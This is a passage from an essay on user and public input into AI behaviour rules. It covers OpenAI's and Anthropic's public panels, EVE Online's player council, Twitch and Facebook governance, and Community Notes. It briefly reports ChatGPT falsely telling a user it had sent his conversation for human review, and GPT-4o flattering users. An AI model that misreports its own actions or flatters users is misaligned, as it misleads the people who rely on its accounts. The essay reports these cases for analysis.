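The refusal is easier to defend than it may look, because the danger comes from a campaign that sends a million people individually written messages. A participant who sees one request for a leaflet aimed at retired nurses has little reason to object, since a single prompt cannot reveal such a campaign. Even experienced users would not see it, because only the company can see how everyone uses the model.

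OpenAI concedes the same weakness in the study as a whole. Participants judged each case in isolation, without having time to deliberate or having to weigh trade-offs. They could support erotica, for example, without thinking about children's safety or emotional dependence on a chatbot. The company also admits that it never asked participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant, and that heavy automation may make the process seem less legitimate.

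These are good reasons to doubt a panel's answer, but they also make it easy for a company to set aside any answer it dislikes. Of the three proposals described here, OpenAI accepted the one that left its policy mostly unchanged. OpenAI did publish the participants' responses, which lets outsiders check how it interpreted them. It could answer the objection about trade-offs by explaining its concern about targeting to the same participants and asking whether that changed their minds.

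### Anthropic's 2023 experiment

Anthropic had already let a public panel write most of a model's rules, although only for research. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that studies public input into technology. It built on Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model compares possible answers using a written list of principles and then learns to produce the better ones. The experiment replaced the list Anthropic's staff had compiled for Claude with one drawn from the public.

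The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, because the survey company did not track it.

They also required familiarity with AI. A screening questionnaire asked people what they had discussed with friends or family in the past month and what news they had read in the past four months. According to the paper's appendix, people had to choose generative AI for both questions, though the main text suggests that one was enough. Pilot studies without this screening had attracted more nonsense. Huang and colleagues thought the screening would have little effect on the sample, because 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But people can have heard of ChatGPT without having discussed it in the past month, so the panel was probably unusually interested in AI. The questionnaire didn't ask whether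 people used AI.

Participants used Polis, an online tool for finding points of agreement in a large group. Each person saw short statements about how an AI should behave and voted to agree, disagree or pass. After 30 votes, they could add statements of their own for others to vote on. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. Participants submitted 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything irrelevant to training, 275 statements remained.

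### How Polis finds agreement across groups

Polis sorts people by how they vote, not by age or party. It places participants with similar votes near one another on a two-dimensional map, then divides the map into clusters. In this experiment it found two groups, with about two thirds of participants in one and a third in the other.

The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the estimated chances that a random member of each group would agree with it. Suppose 95 percent of the larger group and 50 percent of the smaller group like a statement. About 80 percent of all participants support it, but its score is only 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475. A statement that 75 percent of each group likes has less support overall but a higher score, 0.56. The method therefore favours statements that both groups accept over those that only the larger group loves. (X's Community Notes is based on a similar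 idea.)

For the final list, the researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own list. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723, which requires about 85 percent support in each group if support is equal, or 72 percent in one group if the other is unanimous.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still amounts to a kind of majority rule. This objection is unfair to the scoring method, which the researchers chose partly to prevent majority rule. But the method protects a minority only if its members vote differently enough to form a cluster. If 5 percent of each group strongly opposed a statement and everyone else supported it, the score would be 0.90 and the statement would easily qualify. Heavy users could be such a minority, since they are few and might share most of the public's views but strongly disagree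 on one subject.

The emphasis on consensus also produced rather bland principles. One is that the model should choose the response that "has the most good qualities", which doesn't help with any difficult case. Huang and colleagues admit that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it, and that the list doesn't establish which principle takes priority when two conflict. Those decisions are most of the hard work in writing a behaviour specification. By ranking real answers, OpenAI's participants revealed disagreements with the Model Spec in specific cases involving politics and sex, which a list of widely accepted principles would probably have hidden.

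### The two models

About half of the ideas on the public's list also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. Its principles also tended to describe good behaviour, while Anthropic's more often described behaviour to avoid.

The researchers trained one model on each list and kept everything else the same, so they could attribute differences between the models to the lists. The two models scored about the same on general knowledge (72.3 percent for the public model and 72.4 for the other) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2). On a test of social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. The public's principle about disabled people may explain the disability result, but the researchers didn't test principles one at a time.

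Human raters found the models about equally helpful. The harmlessness result is unclear. The model trained on Anthropic's list scored 22 points higher on a rating scale like the one used in chess, a small difference that implies raters preferred it about 53 percent of the time. The paper's text treats this as a score for harmlessness, but its table labels it harmfulness, which would reverse the result.

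The models also handled some questions differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. Examples like this suggest that the public's principles made the model less evasive about facts. But two of the researchers wrote the prompts to bring out differences, so the examples don't show how often the models would differ in normal use.

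The experiment never measured whether the public model followed the public's principles. More than a year later, *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had tested how closely models trained this way follow a particular principle. This matters for giving users a say, because a company can accept their wording and still end up with a model that does not follow it.

One of the panel's ideas reached a product. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this research. Anthropic's own list of principles had not focused specifically on accessibility, so the panel corrected an omission. Panel members did not need long experience with chatbots to think of the idea.

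### What a broad sample gains and loses

A broad sample is much better than a feedback inbox at showing how many people want something. In the earlier hypothetical example, 32.5 percent of users wanted a change, but 60 percent of the feedback supported it. A random sample of 1,000 users would come within about 3 percentage points of the true figure 95 percent of the time. Neither company had a truly random sample, since one required English and the other an interest in AI, but people could not increase their share of either panel by sending more feedback.

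The companies could also include people who rarely use AI, or who have stopped using it because they disliked how it behaved. A panel of long-term users would include almost no one who has stopped.

But no member of either panel could report a fault that takes time to appear. OpenAI's participants saw at most 20 prompts, all chosen by the company, so they could not object to a model praising a writer's tenth bad draft in a row unless one of the prompts showed it. Anthropic's participants could raise any subject but saw no examples of the model's behaviour, so they had to imagine what might go wrong. Huang and colleagues suggest showing future participants examples and letting them discuss the statements with one another.

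Ranking isolated answers can also favour flattery, as OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o did. But OpenAI asked panel participants to explain their choices, which may have made them think harder than someone pressing a thumbs-up button.

It may be best to let experienced users choose the cases and have a broad sample of people judge them. Eric von Hippel's team did something similar when it had lead users design circuit-board software and asked other users to rank the result. A novelist who has noticed that a model constantly praises their work could supply ten exchanges about ten drafts, including the poor ones. Panel members would see the pattern in a few minutes and could say whether they wanted a franker default. The novelist would influence what the panel discussed without getting extra votes on the answer.

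Whoever picks the cases can steer the outcome, so this arrangement gives heavy users the same power that OpenAI had in its own study. OpenAI could limit any one group's influence by taking some cases from experienced users, some from people who had stopped using the product and some at random from ordinary conversations whose owners had agreed to share them. It would still need to remove private details, as researchers do with donated chat logs.

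### Whether heavy users want different behaviour

This matters less if heavy users want much the same things as everyone else. OpenAI's panel included people with different levels of AI use, but its report gives no results by frequency of use, so there could be a large difference between heavy users and others within the overall 80 percent agreement. For example, the average would still be 80 percent if daily users made up a fifth of the panel and agreed with the ranker 68 percent of the time, while everyone else agreed 83 percent of the time.

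Researchers can look for such differences in public data such as PRISM, a 2024 dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated conversations with 21 language models. Participants also reported in a survey how often they used such models, so researchers can compare the ratings of frequent and infrequent users.

The comparison would need some care because people who use AI every day may be younger, richer or more likely to write software, and any of these could explain a difference in what they want. A survey question about how often someone uses AI also doesn't measure how long they have been using it.

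Heavy users are also a self-selected group, because people who dislike a model's manner tend to leave, while those who like it use it more. If frequent users agreed with the Model Spec more than others do, they might have learned to appreciate its rules, or the rules might have suited them from the start. A company would need to follow the same people over time, including those who leave, to tell these explanations apart.

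Sample size is another difficulty. If 5 percent of a panel of 1,000 are heavy users, the company has only 50 of them. On a question that divides people evenly, heavy users and the other panelists would have to differ by about 20 percentage points for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. To detect smaller differences, a company would have to recruit several hundred heavy users and then weight them by their true share when estimating what everyone wants.

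The evidence from earlier cases is indirect. The gap that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found between Chatbot Arena's voters and recruited annotators reflects different ways of recruiting people, not different amounts of use. The programmers who wanted Claude Code to think longer had more demanding work than most users. It is reasonable to expect heavy users to differ from others on speed, tone and refusals, but a company should measure the direction and size of the difference rather than assume them.

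### Who is consulted on the current documents

OpenAI says that anyone at the company can propose a change to the Model Spec, that dozens of people have contributed text, and that a group drawn from several departments approves the result. Outsiders can influence it through feedback forms, public criticism and studies such as the one on collective alignment. Long-term users can take part in all of these, but they have no separate role and no more claim to a reply than new users.

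In its release notes, OpenAI credits the collective alignment study with several improvements in the September 2025 Model Spec update. It mentions no public panel in the notes for the October 2025, December 2025 or August 2026 updates. Clinicians informed the October update, and the December update added principles for teenagers.

The August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". More than a year earlier, ChatGPT had falsely told Allan Brooks that it had sent his conversation for human review, which showed the need for such a section. There is no sign that his complaint led to it, but an experienced user's transcript can justify a rule like this better than a survey can.

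Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection of the October 2026 Model Spec on how past conversations and stored memories should shape the model's understanding of what a person wants. This guidance may help or harm long-term users more than most, depending on whether the model draws the right conclusions from their years of history.

The same update removes much of the detailed style guidance. GPT-4o's supporters complained largely about style, and users with similar complaints will now have less published text to cite when they argue that a change in tone is a fault. Newsroom America also reports that, in OpenAI's view, the company writes the Model Spec and sets the limits, and users direct the model's work within them.

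Anthropic announced its current approach in *Claude's new constitution* on 22 January 2026. Valentine (2026), in *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, identifies the philosopher Amanda Askell, who leads the team that shapes Claude's character, as the constitution's main author. Anthropic says that many people "at Anthropic and beyond" contributed, as did several Claude models. According to Scientific American's *Should religious thinkers help shape AI?*, the company has also consulted theologians and ethicists as it refines Claude's behaviour.

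Anthropic does not appear to have given long-term users a defined role in this work, or to have repeated its 2023 experiment for the new constitution. Some contributors must use Claude heavily, especially those on Anthropic's staff. But the Claude Code faults showed that employees can use a product all day and still miss problems that customers see, and a theologian whom Anthropic consults about grief offers a different kind of knowledge from that of a long-term user.

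It would also be harder to repeat the experiment now. The 2023 list consisted of short, separate instructions, so the researchers could replace Anthropic's sentences with the public's. The new constitution is a long explanation of Anthropic's reasoning, which Claude is supposed to apply with judgement, and OpenAI has moved some way in the same direction by organising the Model Spec around values. A vote on a single sentence doesn't show what to change in such a document. Asking people to rank a model's answers would still work, because it tests how the model behaves whatever form its instructions take.

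## Elected and appointed user councils on platforms

A standing user council keeps the same members for a year or more, so they can learn how a company works and comment on its plans before it builds anything. OpenAI's and Anthropic's public panels, by contrast, gave their answers once and then dispersed. Players of the online game EVE Online have elected a standing council, the Council of Stellar Management, since 2008. Its voters seem to be very heavy users, and it has lasted long enough to show what happens when a company gives such users a formal say.

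### From corruption scandal to advisory council

EVE Online is a science-fiction game whose players all share one universe. They mine, trade and fight, and many join alliances that go to war over territory. The game's Icelandic developer, CCP Games, changed its name to Fenris Creations in 2026.

Wealth in the game can take months to build up, so players care a great deal about cheating by staff. In *On Recent Allegations* (CCP t20, February 2007), a developer admitted to unlawfully obtaining blueprints, which players need to manufacture ships. *"Democracy" in a Virtual World* (Ireland, 2013), an anthropology thesis based on research among players, describes the anger that followed. Players alleged that the company had known about the offence for eight months, and that profits from the blueprints had helped one alliance destroy another.

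CCP Games' chief executive, Hilmar Pétursson, first proposed that players elect nine people to fly to Iceland and judge the staff's honesty, according to Shacknews' *EVE Online Players to Elect Anti-Corruption Inspectors*. By the time the council started work, its main job was to give advice. CCP Games stressed in its 2008 launch notice, *The Council of Stellar Management*, that the council "will not have any formal power within CCP".

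Before it introduced elections, CCP Games picked the members of an earlier council from volunteers, and Ireland reports that this council failed partly because its members were too much alike. The elected council kept a little of the inspector's role. *The CSM* (CCP Xhagen, 2009) includes accounts by several members, and one describes the second council reviewing how the company had handled a bug that some players had exploited.

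### Who votes

CCP Games' *CSM 20* (2025) gives the vote to every account that has a paid subscription and has been active for at least 60 days. People with free accounts can stand for election but can't vote. Candidates must prove who they are, because the company needs a real name for the confidentiality agreement.

EVE University Wiki's *Council of Stellar Management* explains that each account gets its own ballot. Someone who pays for five accounts therefore has five votes, so the heaviest users have extra influence even without organised voting. Each account that votes also earns a free ship.

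The highest turnout on record was in 2012, at 59,109 votes, or 16.63 percent of those eligible, according to CCP Games' *CSM 7*. Turnout was 12.12 percent a year later, according to Ireland. The company has published totals without percentages for recent elections. CCP Games' *Here's Your CSM 20!* (2025) reported 49,870 voters, although some people must have voted more than once. The total fell by about a third in November 2026, to 32,675, according to *Introducing Your CSM21 Representatives* (wilhelm2451, 2026), a post by a blogger who belongs to Goonswarm, one of the game's largest alliances. That is close to the totals for 2022 (30,814) and 2024 (35,701).

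Voters differ from typical players. CCP Games' *Welcome to CSM17!* reports that voters' average logged-in time in 2022 was a little over 178 days (more than 4,200 hours). In 2012, women made up 5.11 percent of the game's users and 3.51 percent of its voters.

### How alliances win seats

People predicted from the start that big groups would take over the council. When the company announced its plan in 2007, Koster's *Eve democratic?* quoted a player's sarcastic assurance that the winners would never be "favored stooges for the resident uber-guilds". Engadget's *EVE Online's sixth CSM election results are in* (2011) reported that organised voting had secured seats for several leaders in territorial warfare. Their alliances are based in "null sec", the lawless regions where players can conquer territory. EVE University's *CSM 16 Elections* says that many major null-sec groups ask all their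 members to vote for a particular candidate.

Players now elect ten members by single transferable vote. Each voter ranks up to ten candidates, and a candidate wins a seat by reaching a set number of votes, called the quota. With ten seats, the usual quota is just over an eleventh of the votes, since no more than ten candidates can reach it. Any votes a winner has above the quota move to those voters' next choices. If nobody reaches the quota, the candidate in last place is eliminated and those votes also move to the voters' next choices.

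In 2026 the quota for a seat was an eleventh of the votes, or about 2,970. Goonswarm got 6,470 accounts to submit the same ballot, enough for two seats with about 530 votes left over. Its third candidate needed support from other voters and was elected after 22 rounds of counting. Two other alliances, Fraternity and Brave, had 2,029 and 1,081 accounts following their suggested ballots. Both fell short of the quota, but each won a seat with the help of votes transferred from other candidates. Six of the ten elected members came from null-sec alliances.

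Goonswarm cast 20 percent of the ballots and won 30 percent of the elected seats, which is not very unfair relative to the votes cast. The larger distortion comes from people who don't vote. If turnout in 2026 was 15 percent, for example, Goonswarm's 6,470 accounts were only about 3 percent of the electorate.

The single transferable vote can't correct for low turnout, and it may help large alliances. Under the old system each voter chose one person, and in 2012 the most popular candidate received over 10,000 votes but filled only one seat. With a transferable vote and the 14 seats then available, 10,000 votes would have been enough for about two and a half seats. CCP adopted the new system in 2013 partly because it thought such surplus votes were wasted. Small groups also benefit, since their members can vote for a favourite who has no chance of winning and still influence the result. But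 a big alliance no longer has to plan how to divide its supporters among several candidates.

The company checks the alliances more directly by filling two further seats itself, choosing from the candidates who finished between 11th and 20th. In 2026 it chose an economics specialist and a player from "low sec", which has somewhat more law than null sec. This reduced the null-sec share of the council from six of ten seats to six of twelve.

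The same power lets the company choose people who agree with it. wilhelm2451 suspects that the company picked the low-sec player to support further restrictions on null-sec alliances, and complains that it has long ignored those alliances' representatives. As a Goonswarm member, wilhelm2451 has an obvious reason to say so. But the company explained its two choices in 2025 only as a way to "round out areas of expertise", so outsiders have little evidence to rebut the suspicion.

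### What members see and what they can tell voters

Under the current rules, which CCP Games publishes under the council's name, members comment on the company's priorities and long-term plans, on early ideas that it may never build, and on features already in development. They talk to staff online throughout the year, can attend a five-day summit in Iceland at the company's expense, and get free subscriptions for up to five accounts. All members sign a confidentiality agreement, and the company can dismiss anyone who breaks it.

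Early access matters because following advice costs least before work begins. Gianturco (2012), the council's chairman, wrote in *Giving Your Players a Voice* that once a company can show an idea in public, it has already spent the money and won't change course. He compares early access with game forums, where people react to nearly finished changes and mix their feedback with threats to quit.

Secrecy makes it hard for voters to judge their representatives. A member who talks the company out of a bad idea usually can't tell anyone that the idea existed. Ireland found that this secrecy contributed to a wide gap between what the council did and what players believed about it. Some members published detailed minutes and blogs, which helped, but these could cover only what the company agreed to release.

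The council also heard from a narrower group than it was designed to. At first, players posted proposals on a public forum, and the council voted on which to send to the company. Players expected the company to carry out whatever passed, and felt cheated when it didn't. Later councils stopped voting on proposals. Many of the members Ireland interviewed no longer read the forum and relied on private messages and informal chat, often within the alliances that had elected them. A developer told Ireland that members were "super users" who understood the whole game better than casual players did. Even if that is true, members can't learn what casual players want just by knowing the game well.

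The company limits members to three one-year terms, after which they must take a year off. Gianturco had argued against term limits because new members spent months learning how the company worked, and the early council soon ran out of talented candidates. However, people who stay for many years may come to depend on the access and the trips. The limit seems a reasonable compromise, though it's unclear whether it has made members more independent.

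### Predicting a failure and taking the blame

The third council sent the company 90 issues in 2009. Its chairman reported that the company had accepted most of them and had already implemented 19 in a single expansion (a major update to the game). The developers may have made some of these changes anyway. Another member, John Zastrow, called contact with the company "hilariously limited" and said the council had real discussions with developers on only one weekend. He thought some developers listened politely without taking anything in.

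The council's best-known success was its warning about an expansion called Incarna. Gianturco says the council strongly criticised Incarna before its release in 2011, but the company released it anyway and began selling virtual items. Players feared it would soon sell advantages in combat, and they rioted inside the game. The company called the council to Iceland and promised not to sell such advantages, and Gianturco thinks players believed the promise because the council could confirm it. About a fifth of the company's 600 staff later lost their jobs. The next expansion, Crucible, followed a long list of the council's requests, and many players came back.

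Gianturco chaired the council and had a strong motive to present it as the company's saviour. He also says that it warned against an earlier expansion that failed, but he doesn't say how many of its warnings proved wrong. Even so, experienced players apparently recognised a bad product before it reached the public. The council had very little influence until customers revolted, and afterwards it was useful mainly because it had a list of fixes ready.

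The company also used the council's approval to deflect blame. In Gianturco's account, the fifth council readily approved a proposal to remove jump bridges, structures that let an alliance's ships cross its territory quickly. The idea had come from the company, but many furious players blamed their representatives and voted them out at the next election. He presents this as a benefit to developers, because a council can "shoulder some of the responsibility". For the players it looks more like co-option, since their representatives took the blame for a decision they had no power to make.

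In the 2011 election, several seats went to null-sec alliances, which had the most to lose from the removal of jump bridges. As a result, Gianturco, who led Goonswarm, became chairman. The vote therefore reflected general player opinion less than the preceding account suggests. Casual players may have been equally angry, or may hardly have noticed. The dispute has also never quite ended, because the restriction that wilhelm2451 complained about in 2026 affected the modern version of jump bridges.

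### Inside information and mistaken punishment

Members who know about a change in advance can profit from it. In September 2009, during a summit in Iceland, a member known in the game as Larkonis Trassler learned of a planned design change and bought items he expected to rise in value. *A CSM delegate resigns* (CCP Xhagen, 2009) puts the purchases at 5 billion ISK, the game's currency, half of them through a second character. The company noticed almost at once, banned his accounts and seized the items, and he resigned. He wrote that he had never planned to use what he learned, but the temptation was too great once he knew. He advised anyone who wasn't sure they could resist it not to run for the council.

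The company could catch him quickly because it records every trade in the game. A member who passes information to somebody else is harder to catch, as the next scandal showed. On 8 April 2019 CCP Games' *Announcement* (2019) accused a member known as Brisc Rubal of giving someone in his alliance confidential information that another person then used for illicit trades. The company removed him from the council, banned him from the game for life and suspended two other players for a year. It said that the council itself had reported the matter, and promised to ban electronic devices from future summit sessions.

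Brisc Rubal denied the allegations. On 25 April, CCP Grendel's *Final Statement On Brisc Rubal Follow Up Investigation* (2019) announced that none of the three had broken the rules and that the company had acted on "unsubstantiated assumptions". The company apologised and restored their accounts and property. GamesIndustry.biz's *Banned Republican politician restored to EVE Online council following investigation* reports that Brisc Rubal also regained his council seat.

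The company investigated the case, decided it and announced the verdict to the community before properly checking its evidence. It corrected itself within 17 days, but an elected representative could lose his seat without an independent review. Confidentiality rules make such mistakes hard for outsiders to spot. Engadget's *Ankhesentapemkah removed from EVE's Council of Stellar Management* (2010) describes an earlier removal for a breach that the company never explained, which left players to guess whether the punishment was fair.

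Publicly naming a disciplined council member can also be justified. In March 2012 the council's chairman attacked another player during a panel at the company's convention. GM Salmon explained in *Alliance Panel at Fanfest 2012* why the company was breaking its usual silence about discipline, and said the chairman had resigned and given up his place on the next council. The audience had seen what happened, but when the evidence is private, the company would do better to suspend a member's access quietly, show them the evidence and let someone independent decide before it names anyone.

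### Twitch's appointed council

The live-streaming service Twitch appointed a Safety Advisory Council in 2020. PhoneArena's *Twitch cuts its entire Safety Advisory Council* describes nine members, a mix of streamers, moderators and experts on online harassment. Tubefilter (2024) reports that Twitch paid them between $10,000 and $20,000 a year. According to NBC New York, they advised on subjects such as Twitch's nudity policy and "hate raids", in which crowds of accounts flood a streamer's chat with abuse.

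This arrangement avoided some of the problems EVE had. No faction could win seats by organising, the streamers and moderators knew the harm firsthand, and the experts could compare Twitch with other services. Members were also paid, whereas Gianturco describes EVE's representatives as volunteers who often worked several hours a day.

But Twitch decided how long the council's members served, and on 6 May 2024 it called them to a meeting and told them their contracts would end on 31 May. PC Gamer's *Twitch is replacing members on its Safety Advisory Council for Twitch Ambassadors* quotes an email confirming that they would not receive their second payment for the year. Twitch said the council would continue, mostly with people from its ambassador programme, which had about 180 members.

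Replacing nine professional advisers with a larger group of streamers may have given users more influence, and the new ambassadors might report a wider range of experience. But Twitch chose the ambassadors, who value their connection to the company. The change also removed outsiders with careers of their own, such as academics, who can criticise Twitch without risking an income from streaming. Twitch had laid off more than 500 employees earlier that year, so saving money may explain the decision better than a wish to represent users.

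### Facebook's votes

In 2009, after protests over changes to its terms of service, Facebook promised to let all users vote on any proposed policy change that attracted more than 7,000 comments. The result would be binding if at least 30 percent of active users took part, and advisory otherwise.

Facebook held three votes under this system. The figures below are approximate.

| Vote | Votes cast | Votes needed for 30 percent | Result |
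|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 666,000 | 60 million | 74% for the new terms |
| June 2012 | 343,000 | 270 million | 87% for keeping the existing policies |
| December 2012 | 669,000 | 300 million | 88% against the changes |

Turnout in Facebook's user votes was highest in 2009, at about a third of one percent. A December 2012 proposal included abolishing the votes, and Facebook adopted it although nearly nine in ten voters objected.

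Worrying about letting 669,000 self-selected voters decide for a billion users was sensible. But the turnout threshold was so high that users could never overrule Facebook. Even in EVE Online, where players spend thousands of hours and get a free ship for voting, record turnout was little more than half the level Facebook required.

The threshold for triggering a vote, by contrast, was too low, so a small organised group could force a vote that no group of any realistic size could win. Only 7,000 comments were needed, although Facebook had around 900 million users by 2012. Austrian privacy campaigners helped to collect far more than that before the June vote. Facebook fairly complained that the rule rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality.

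### What would carry over to an AI company

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have a standing council of elected or appointed users, so there are no terms to compare with EVE's. OpenAI's council on well-being is the closest equivalent, but its members are experts. Some AI companies may consult selected customers privately, as software firms often do, but these customers would mainly represent paying businesses.

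EVE players are better placed than chatbot users to represent one another. They play in the same world and constantly see what others want as they trade with them, recruit them and fight them. An alliance leader knows how a change to jump bridges would affect the enemy. Most people use a chatbot alone, so a novelist who has worked with Claude every day for two years may have no idea how nurses or teenagers use it, and can't observe them doing so. Chatbot users also have few organisations through which a representative could ask them.

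On the other hand, chatbot users' interests conflict less directly. Weakening one alliance in EVE strengthens its rivals, whereas a programmer can choose a blunt style without making anyone else's chatbot less friendly. A council could therefore advise fairly safely on optional settings, but it would need much more evidence about other people before advising on defaults or on rules that protect users who are unwell.

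An open election would be a bad way to fill the seats. Suppose OpenAI held one for ten places and had the same turnout as Facebook's June 2012 vote. With 700 million weekly users, about 266,000 people would vote, and the quota for a seat would be roughly 24,200 votes. The main petition to save GPT-4o had 23,930 signatures by October 2026. If every signatory ranked the same candidate first, they would almost meet the quota on their own, despite being about 0.003 percent of users. They might well deserve to be heard, but the seat would mostly reward them for being organised.

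OpenAI could instead draw members by lot from long-term users who do different kinds of work, and reserve some places for people who have stopped using ChatGPT. Neither the company nor campaigners could then choose the members. The members could supply cases for a broader panel to judge.

Access to confidential information would create similar temptations. A member who builds products on a model could profit from early notice that its price will rise or that it will soon be withdrawn, and the company, unlike CCP, would not have a record of every trade. It would need to require members to declare their business interests and leave discussions that affect those interests. It could also keep prices and launch dates out of the meetings, since a council doesn't need them to judge whether a model flatters people.

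The agreement should also let members publish their objections after a model is released, alongside the company's reply. Some OpenAI testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update of April 2025 before its release, and the company overruled them, much as CCP overruled its council on Incarna. OpenAI could have ignored another group of advisers just as easily if their objections had stayed private. With publication, users would know who had warned of what, and the company would have to explain why it went ahead.

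## Counting self-selected users' votes on Community Notes and LMArena

Some platforms count the votes of anyone who volunteers and have no user council. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, uses a formula to stop the larger political side from winning every vote. LMArena, a website that ranks AI models, doesn't correct for who votes, and AI companies have learned to compete for its visitors' approval.

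### How Community Notes scores a note

On X's Community Notes, volunteers write short corrections, called notes, for posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Volunteers need a verified phone number and an account at least six months old, and they rate notes before they earn the right to write them. A note becomes visible to everyone once enough raters who normally disagree have found it helpful.

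*Birdwatch* (2022), which takes its title from the system's original name, sets out the core model:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

A program looks for the values that best reproduce the ratings people gave. It uses the pattern of agreement and disagreement to work out a position for each rater and note, which is a number on a scale. When a rater and a note are on the same side of zero, the product of their positions is positive, so the model predicts a better rating regardless of the note's quality. X doesn't use any information about raters' politics. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) stresses that X infers their range of views entirely from how they rated other notes.

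Only the helpfulness term determines whether a note is shown. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a note appears if the term is at least 0.40, fails if it is −0.08 or lower, and otherwise waits for more ratings. The model penalises large values, five times as heavily for helpfulness and leniency as for positions. It therefore attributes support to a shared position where possible, and only the remaining support can raise the note's helpfulness term.

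Suppose 80 percent of raters are on one side and 20 percent on the other. Ninety percent of the larger side and 10 percent of the smaller side like note A, while 65 percent of each side like note B. Note A wins by 74 percent to 65 on a simple average, but note B wins by 65 percent to 50 if each side has equal weight.

In the formula, this example puts the larger side at +1 and the smaller at −1, and ignores the mean and leniency. Note A has a helpfulness of 0.50 and a position of 0.40, which gives 0.90 for the larger side and 0.10 for the smaller. Note B has a helpfulness of 0.65 and a position of zero.

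This example simplifies the algorithm. The real program estimates everyone's position from patchy data and shrinks its estimates towards zero, so these numbers can't be compared with the 0.40 threshold. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) also describes safeguards that X has added, such as looking for cliques of people who rate the same notes.

### Notes that never appear

The notes seem to be fairly accurate. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines, which found 97 percent of them entirely accurate. That study covered only one subject, and most of the recent figures measure whether raters accepted a note, not whether it was true.

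Most Community Notes never reach the public. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the think tank R Street Institute, analysed 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026 and found that 8.9 percent of human-written notes and 18.0 percent of AI-written ones were shown. Many of the others had too few ratings to appear. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, report that 54 percent of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings, which is in practice the minimum. Some undecided notes had dozens of ratings, most of them favourable, but nearly all the support came from one side.

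The requirement for agreement is hardest to meet on the most divisive subjects. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found no note on 93.1 percent of the false claims it examined about the US midterm elections. The figure doesn't show how many of those claims had a note waiting for approval.

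In at least one case, no note passed even though raters had plenty to choose from. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, describes a false claim that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. California's governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement officials all disputed it, and both people and AI programs submitted notes. DiResta, who has studied election rumours for years, supports Community Notes partly because its corrections can persuade people who distrust professional fact-checkers. Requiring agreement from both sides makes the corrections credible to both, but it also lets either side block a true one.

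### A few people who do most of the work

Community Notes has its own heavy users. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that the top 1 percent of writers had produced 36 percent of all helpful notes since the start of 2024. In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) analysed about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million people and found that a fifth of the raters had supplied about 80 percent of the ratings.

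Nudo and colleagues also found that the most active raters were more politically polarised than the rest. They inferred each person's leaning from ratings of notes on posts by Democrats and Republicans, and counted approval of a correction to a Democrat's post as a sign of opposition to Democrats. This measure is questionable because the correction may have been right. Someone who mostly reads notes about one party's posts could look partisan just by approving the accurate ones, although choosing to focus on that party may itself be partisan.

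The researchers then reran X's published algorithm without the most active raters. Removing ten people hid 4,587 of the 152,565 visible notes, or 3 percent. That is a large effect for ten people, but they had presumably rated an enormous number of notes. The paper doesn't report what happens when the same number of ratings is removed at random, so it's hard to tell how much of the effect comes from who these people are and how much from notes that were only just above the threshold.

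Even the most active rater can rate each note only once. The formula discounts support that comes from a shared position, but it doesn't limit how many notes one person helps to decide. Nudo and colleagues suggest capping people's activity or giving hyperactive raters less weight. Many notes already have too few ratings, so a general cap would leave even more undecided. It would be better to reduce hyperactive raters' weight only on notes that already have enough other raters.

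### Organised downvoting

Coordinated groups have tried to influence ratings on Community Notes. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that corrected an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and was rated helpful about three hours after someone proposed it. The author of the original post then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and after about a day it lost its helpful status. Researchers at Columbia's Tow Center found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and one other. The timing suggests the appeal had an effect, but a note can also lose its status because ordinary raters who arrive later dislike it.

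Blocking a note should be easier than promoting one, because a group promoting a false note has to win over raters on both sides, or imitate them convincingly, while a group blocking a true note only has to prevent agreement between them. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) tested the algorithm on simulated raters and found that a small minority of bad actors could suppress reliable notes. Simulations can't show how often this succeeds on X, which has safeguards beyond the core model.

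### AI programs that write for human raters

X began admitting AI writers in September 2025. Columbia Journalism Review initially found eight AI accounts writing 5 to 10 percent of the visible notes each day. The news site Indicator reported that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 percent in the first three weeks of May 2026. It described the people behind such accounts as hobbyists and researchers, but DiResta reports that X itself runs the six accounts that dominate AI note-writing. Miller and colleagues confirm that their own program, Community Writer, produced 52 percent of the notes shown in June 2026.

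People still decide which notes appear, and the AI notes use their time well. The Community Writer's notes took up only 22 percent of all ratings. In R Street Institute's data, 88.8 percent of AI notes that received a verdict succeeded, compared with 68.5 percent of human notes. This comparison may overstate the AI programs' success, because the Community Writer withdraws notes that seem likely to fail based on early ratings, sometimes after only three, so some of its failures never receive a verdict.

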